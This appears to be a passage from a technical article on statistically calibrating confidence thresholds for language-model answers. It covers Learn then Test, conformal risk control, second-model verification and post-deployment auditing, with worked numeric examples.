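That bound holds for one threshold. If a team tried 20 thresholds, all with a true risk just above the target, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance 64% of the time. Nearby thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can be well above 5%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at the 0.25% level, which raises the upper bound for 20 errors in 500 from 5.8% to about 7.1%.

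Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test and describe a less costly correction, fixed-sequence testing. The team orders the thresholds before seeing the labels, usually from strictest to loosest. It tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labeled questions, 20 samples per question and a 5% target:

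| Agreement required | Accepted | Wrong | Observed risk | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | Pass |
| 95% | 350 | 8 | 2.3% | 4.1% | Pass |
| 90% | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.8% | Fail, so stop |

The team would require 95% agreement. If it had used a Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds instead, none of these three would have passed. Fixed-sequence testing can also fail if it starts with too strict a threshold. Even with no errors, a threshold must accept at least 59 labeled answers to pass at a 5% target, so if the first one accepts only 40, the procedure stops and returns no threshold.

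Learn then Test bounds the probability that the returned threshold has a true selective risk above the target. That probability is over the draw of the labeled questions, which must be independent and come from the same source as future questions. If many teams each collected their own labels, at most 5% of them would get a threshold that was too loose. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the same kind of guarantee for image classifiers.

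### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker promise and needs less of a safety margin. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assign each question a loss that never increases as the rule gets stricter. One such loss is 1 if the answer is both accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labeled questions and $W$ accepted errors, the method picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

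$$\frac{W+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is an accepted error. With 1,000 questions and a target of 2%, the threshold can let through at most 19 errors, so the one with 20 errors just misses.

This bounds the expected loss on a new question, here the accepted-and-wrong share. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expectation is over both the labeled questions and the new one. These questions must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. An accepted-and-wrong share of 2% corresponds to a selective risk of 4% at 50% coverage and 10% at 20% coverage.

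The method doesn't directly control selective risk, because a stricter rule can raise it. Rejecting 100 correct answers from the set of 500 leaves 20 errors among 400 answers, which raises the error rate from 4% to 5%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the guarantee can fail by an arbitrary amount for losses that can rise as the rule gets stricter. It suggests replacing each loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold. For selective risk, accepted correct answers then no longer offset any errors, and no threshold passes.

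Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, try to control selective risk directly. Their method picks the loosest threshold at which

$$\text{accepted errors}+1\le\alpha\times\text{accepted answers}.$$

With 500 accepted answers and a 5% target, the rule allows 24 errors, while the exact binomial test allows 16. The theorem bounds the probability that a new answer is wrong given that the rule accepted it. This probability is taken over the draw of both the labeled questions and the new question. The only stated assumption is exchangeability.

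That assumption isn't enough. Suppose we rank 25 answers from most to least confident and get three correct, two wrong, then ten pairs of a correct answer followed by a wrong one. We pick one at random as the new answer and calibrate on the other 24 with a target of 50%. If the new answer is wrong, the other 24 contain 11 errors. Since 11 + 1 is half of 24, the rule accepts everything. If the new answer is correct, the others contain 12 errors, so the threshold is stricter and the rule accepts the new answer only if it is one of the first three. The rule therefore accepts 15 of the 25 possible new answers, and 12 of those 15 (80%) are wrong.

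This example is contrived. The overall error rate is close to the target and the score barely ranks the answers, so a single label can move the threshold a long way. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, addresses this problem with a term for the instability of the threshold. If $K$ is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one example is removed, the extra term is

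$$\beta=\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

With a 5% target, 1,000 labels and an average $K$ of 5, $\beta$ is about 0.95 percentage points. The published bound adds $\beta$ directly to the 5%, but the algebra requires dividing $\beta$ by coverage first, so at 50% coverage the bound on selective risk is 6.9%. A team can estimate $K$ by resampling its labeled data, and Angelopoulos expects $K$ to be small when the score ranks answers reasonably well.

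LEC's own tests fit that expectation. Over 500 random splits of a set of common-sense questions, one model's average selective risk was 4.97% with a 5% target. That average is so close to the target that many individual splits probably exceeded it. In return, LEC accepted 72% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers on TriviaQA at the same target, compared with 62% for exact binomial bounds.

Other recent methods offer more limited guarantees. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, claim control only as the number of labels approaches infinity. With a 15% target, their selective risk averaged 14.3% at 46% coverage on conversational questions and 13.8% at 59% coverage on medical ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves finite-sample bounds for thresholds chosen from a grid, but the bounds are useful only if the labeled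 set is large relative to the grid.

Another approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted from a batch. Wang, Aniri and colleagues describe Conformal Alignment, a 2024 method that gives each new answer a p-value based on how many wrong labeled answers have a confidence score at least as high. Suppose there are 999 labeled answers and 100 new ones, and the target rate is 5%. The method can accept the 50 most confident new answers if the least confident of them has a p-value of at most 0.025, which allows up to 24 wrong labeled answers with scores at least as high.

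A batch with no accepted answers counts as having a false discovery rate of zero. If a system accepted no answers in nine of ten batches, and half the answers it accepted in the tenth were wrong, its false discovery rate would be 5%, even though an accepted answer had a 50% chance of being wrong.

| Method | What it bounds | Randomness | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | Chance that true selective risk exceeds the upper bound | Labeled questions | Independent questions from the same source; one threshold fixed in advance |
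| Learn then Test | Chance that the chosen threshold's selective risk exceeds the target | Labeled questions | Independent questions from the same source; thresholds and any test order fixed in advance |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss, such as the accepted-and-wrong share | Labeled questions and the new one | Exchangeable questions; bounded loss that never rises as the rule gets stricter |
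| Conformal Alignment | Average share of wrong answers among those accepted from a batch | Labeled questions and the new batch | Exchangeable questions |
| LEC | Chance that an accepted new answer is wrong | Labeled questions and the new one | Exchangeable questions and, in practice, a stable threshold |

These are all averages over questions, so a selective risk of 5% could mean 1% for history questions and 20% for questions about drug doses. They also depend on the grader. By default, LEC's tests counted an answer as correct if its sentence-similarity score with the reference was at least 0.6, so the 5% limit applied to the share of answers scoring below 0.6, whether or not they were false.

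### A certificate without correctness labels

Akter and colleagues claim a guarantee of the Learn then Test kind for information lift. They state that selective risk stays below the target with 95% probability over the calibration sample. The theorem they cite for this bounds something else, the average lift. Their calibration algorithm sets the threshold at

$$\hat\tau=\hat\Delta-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{\hat c\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

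where $\hat\Delta$ is the average lift in the sample, $\hat v$ and $\hat c$ describe its spread, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The algorithm takes the target risk as an input, but the formula doesn't use it. With the paper's estimates for GPT-4 on a version of Natural Questions, and 500 calibration samples, the threshold is about 0.17 nats below the average lift. It would be the same for a target of 2% or 20%, and the same if every answer in the sample were wrong.

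The proposition about selective risk has no separate proof, and the assumptions cover only the distribution of lift, without connecting lift to correctness. The paper's explanation for why the method blocks dangerous errors also seems backward. According to the paper, such errors have low lift because the weakened model assigns them low probability, but a lower probability under that model raises lift.

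The researchers also used labels in the validation data to choose thresholds and other settings that met the 2% target, then tested on held-out questions. That is a reasonable way to build a rule, but the evidence for 2% then comes from the held-out error counts. On Natural Questions, the stated split leaves about 540 test questions. Coverage of 82.1% and a risk of 1.8% imply about 8 errors among 445 accepted answers, which gives an upper bound of 3.2% on the error rate. The coding set has only 164 problems, fewer than the 500 reportedly used to calibrate each data set. A 15% test split would contain about 25 problems, and the rule would accept about 16 of them. Even with no errors, the upper bound would be 17%.

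### When no threshold is strict enough

Labels can show that no stability threshold will meet a target error rate. Suppose the target is a selective risk of 5%, but 10% of the most stable answers are wrong and less stable answers are wrong at least as often. The strictest threshold then has a selective risk of 10%, and loosening it can't lower that. More labels would only measure the 10% more precisely. The team has to abstain on every question, accept a higher target or add evidence.

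Wang, Aniri and colleagues encountered this with Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, where neither LEC nor the binomial bounds gave a usable threshold for a 5% target. At a 10% target, however, LEC accepted 65% of the correct answers. The floor was far higher in Ding's data, where 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to graduate-level science questions were wrong.

How good does the added evidence need to be? Take 1,000 of the most stable answers, 100 of them wrong. If a further check rejects a share $s$ of the wrong answers and a share $r$ of the correct ones, the remaining selective risk is

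$$\frac{100(1-s)}{100(1-s)+900(1-r)}.$$

If the check never rejects a correct answer, it needs to catch 53% of the errors to reach a 5% error rate among the answers it accepts. If it rejects a tenth of the correct answers, it needs to catch 57%. The team has to measure these shares on stable answers, where a check may do much worse than usual.

### Choosing the added evidence

Calculators and software tests are the best choice where they apply. A calculator's results don't depend on the model's misconceptions, and running a program can expose an error that the model would make every time. But a calculator can confirm the arithmetic in a solution that used the wrong equation, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

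Retrieved documents cover many more questions, including ones about facts that changed after the model was trained. The evidence is only as reliable as its source, as Setiawan's altered passages showed. Two documents that copied the same mistake are not independent sources.

Human reviewers can use all of these and notice that a question is ambiguous, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. If a perfect reviewer corrected a random half of the 1,000 answers, about 50 errors would remain, just few enough to bring the error rate down to 5%. The usual practice of reviewing only the answers with low agreement would leave all 100 errors in place.

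Another model can check almost any answer cheaply. How much this helps depends on whether the second model makes the same mistakes.

### Checking with a second model

Tan and colleagues built a cross-model probe to detect stable errors. They feed the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and record its hidden states. One probe estimates the chance of error from the first model's hidden states, and another does so from the verifier's. The final score is

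$$(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}},$$

with the weight $\lambda$ chosen on validation data. The verifier only has to read the answer, so it doesn't need to generate one of its own. These are the AUROCs on stable errors, without and with the verifier, for probes trained and tested on the same data set:

| Answering model | SciQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.79 → 0.85 |
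| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.93 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.85 |

The average gain was about 0.06, and about 0.08 when the probes were trained on one data set and tested on the other. That is encouraging for a team whose users ask questions unlike those in its labeled set. However, the tests didn't require every correct answer to be stable, so the probe might do worse in a system that already requires agreement.

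Much of the benefit may come from using a better model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, and adding the original model's probe raised this to only 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight on the original probe was zero. A 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier still raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845, so a small model from another family can also help. The method needs access to hidden states, which providers of closed models don't usually offer.

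Tan and colleagues argue for using a second model because they found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors recurred as the same stable error in Llama 3.1 70B. This seems to conflict with Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 and Claude often chose the same wrong option.

The two results have different denominators. Tan and colleagues start with every stable error by one model, including those on questions that the other model gets right. Ding counts only questions that both models got wrong, and these had four options, so the models were much more likely to match by chance. The 9.6% could also be well above chance, since two models rarely give the same wrong free-text answer independently. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that two models shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as expected, which is compatible with a second model catching most of the errors.

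Suppose a team accepts a stable answer only if a second model consistently gives the same answer. Of the 1,000 stable answers, 900 are correct, and the second model agrees with 80% of those. If it repeats 9.6% of the 100 errors, about 10 errors remain among 730 accepted answers, and selective risk falls to 1.3%. If it repeats half of them, selective risk is 6.5%, still above the 5% target. The team meets the target only if the second model repeats at most 37 of the errors.

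A different developer's model is a sensible first choice, but measuring how many of the first model's stable errors it repeats requires labels. The Llama model in Tan and colleagues' comparison was much larger than the Qwen model, and two strong models from 2026 might share more errors.

After adding a second model or any other check, the team should set the threshold again for the whole system. When Wang, Aniri and colleagues sent Qwen2.5-3B's uncertain answers to Llama 3.1 8B, they reliably met the overall error target only when they set the two models' thresholds together rather than separately. Coverage at a 5% error target rose from 20.3% with Qwen alone to 33.9% with both models, but using Llama for every question would have given 33.4%. The main benefit of combining them was that Qwen could handle about half of the accepted answers.

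### Auditing after deployment

A threshold that was safe at launch can stop being safe, so a team needs to keep labeling answers. It should draw a random sample from all accepted answers, including the most stable ones. User complaints are a poor substitute, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

Suppose a service accepts 10,000 answers a week, 8,000 of them unanimous. Auditors check 200 unanimous answers and find 8 errors (4%), then check 200 non-unanimous answers and find 30 (15%). The unanimous answers are more reliable, but they contain an estimated 320 errors a week, compared with 300 among the rest. A team that audited only the non-unanimous answers would miss more than half of the errors.

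Sampling the two groups at different rates gives a better estimate for the smaller group, but the team then has to weight the results:

$$0.8\times 4\%+0.2\times 15\%=6.2\%.$$

Simply dividing 38 errors by 400 audited answers would give 9.5%.

An audit also needs a rule for raising an alarm. If the normal error rate is 4%, a weekly random sample of 200 should contain about 8 errors. An alarm set at 14 or more errors would go off by chance in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the alarm would go off about three weeks in four. The team can pool several weeks of audits to detect smaller changes.

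Audits of accepted answers can justify a stricter threshold but not a looser one, because they contain no information about the answers the rule rejected. To consider a looser threshold, the team must also label some rejected answers. If the team adjusts the threshold after every audit, it is again trying many thresholds and needs to correct for that.

A change to the model, retrieval system, sampling temperature or number of samples requires new labels before the next audit. A new model gives different answers, so labels on the old model's answers no longer describe the system, although the team can reuse the questions and any reference answers that are still true. A prompt change can matter as much as a new model, as it did in the car-wash tests.

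Changes in what users ask are harder to notice, since the software stays the same. If only the mix of topics changes, the team can reweight the labeled questions. Suppose selective risk is 2% on general questions and 12% on medical ones, and medical questions rise from 10% to 40% of accepted answers. Overall selective risk rises from 3% to 6%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* extends its bounds to such changes. But reweighting assumes that the error rate within each topic hasn't changed. If the medical questions have also become harder, or the correct answers have changed, the team needs new labels.
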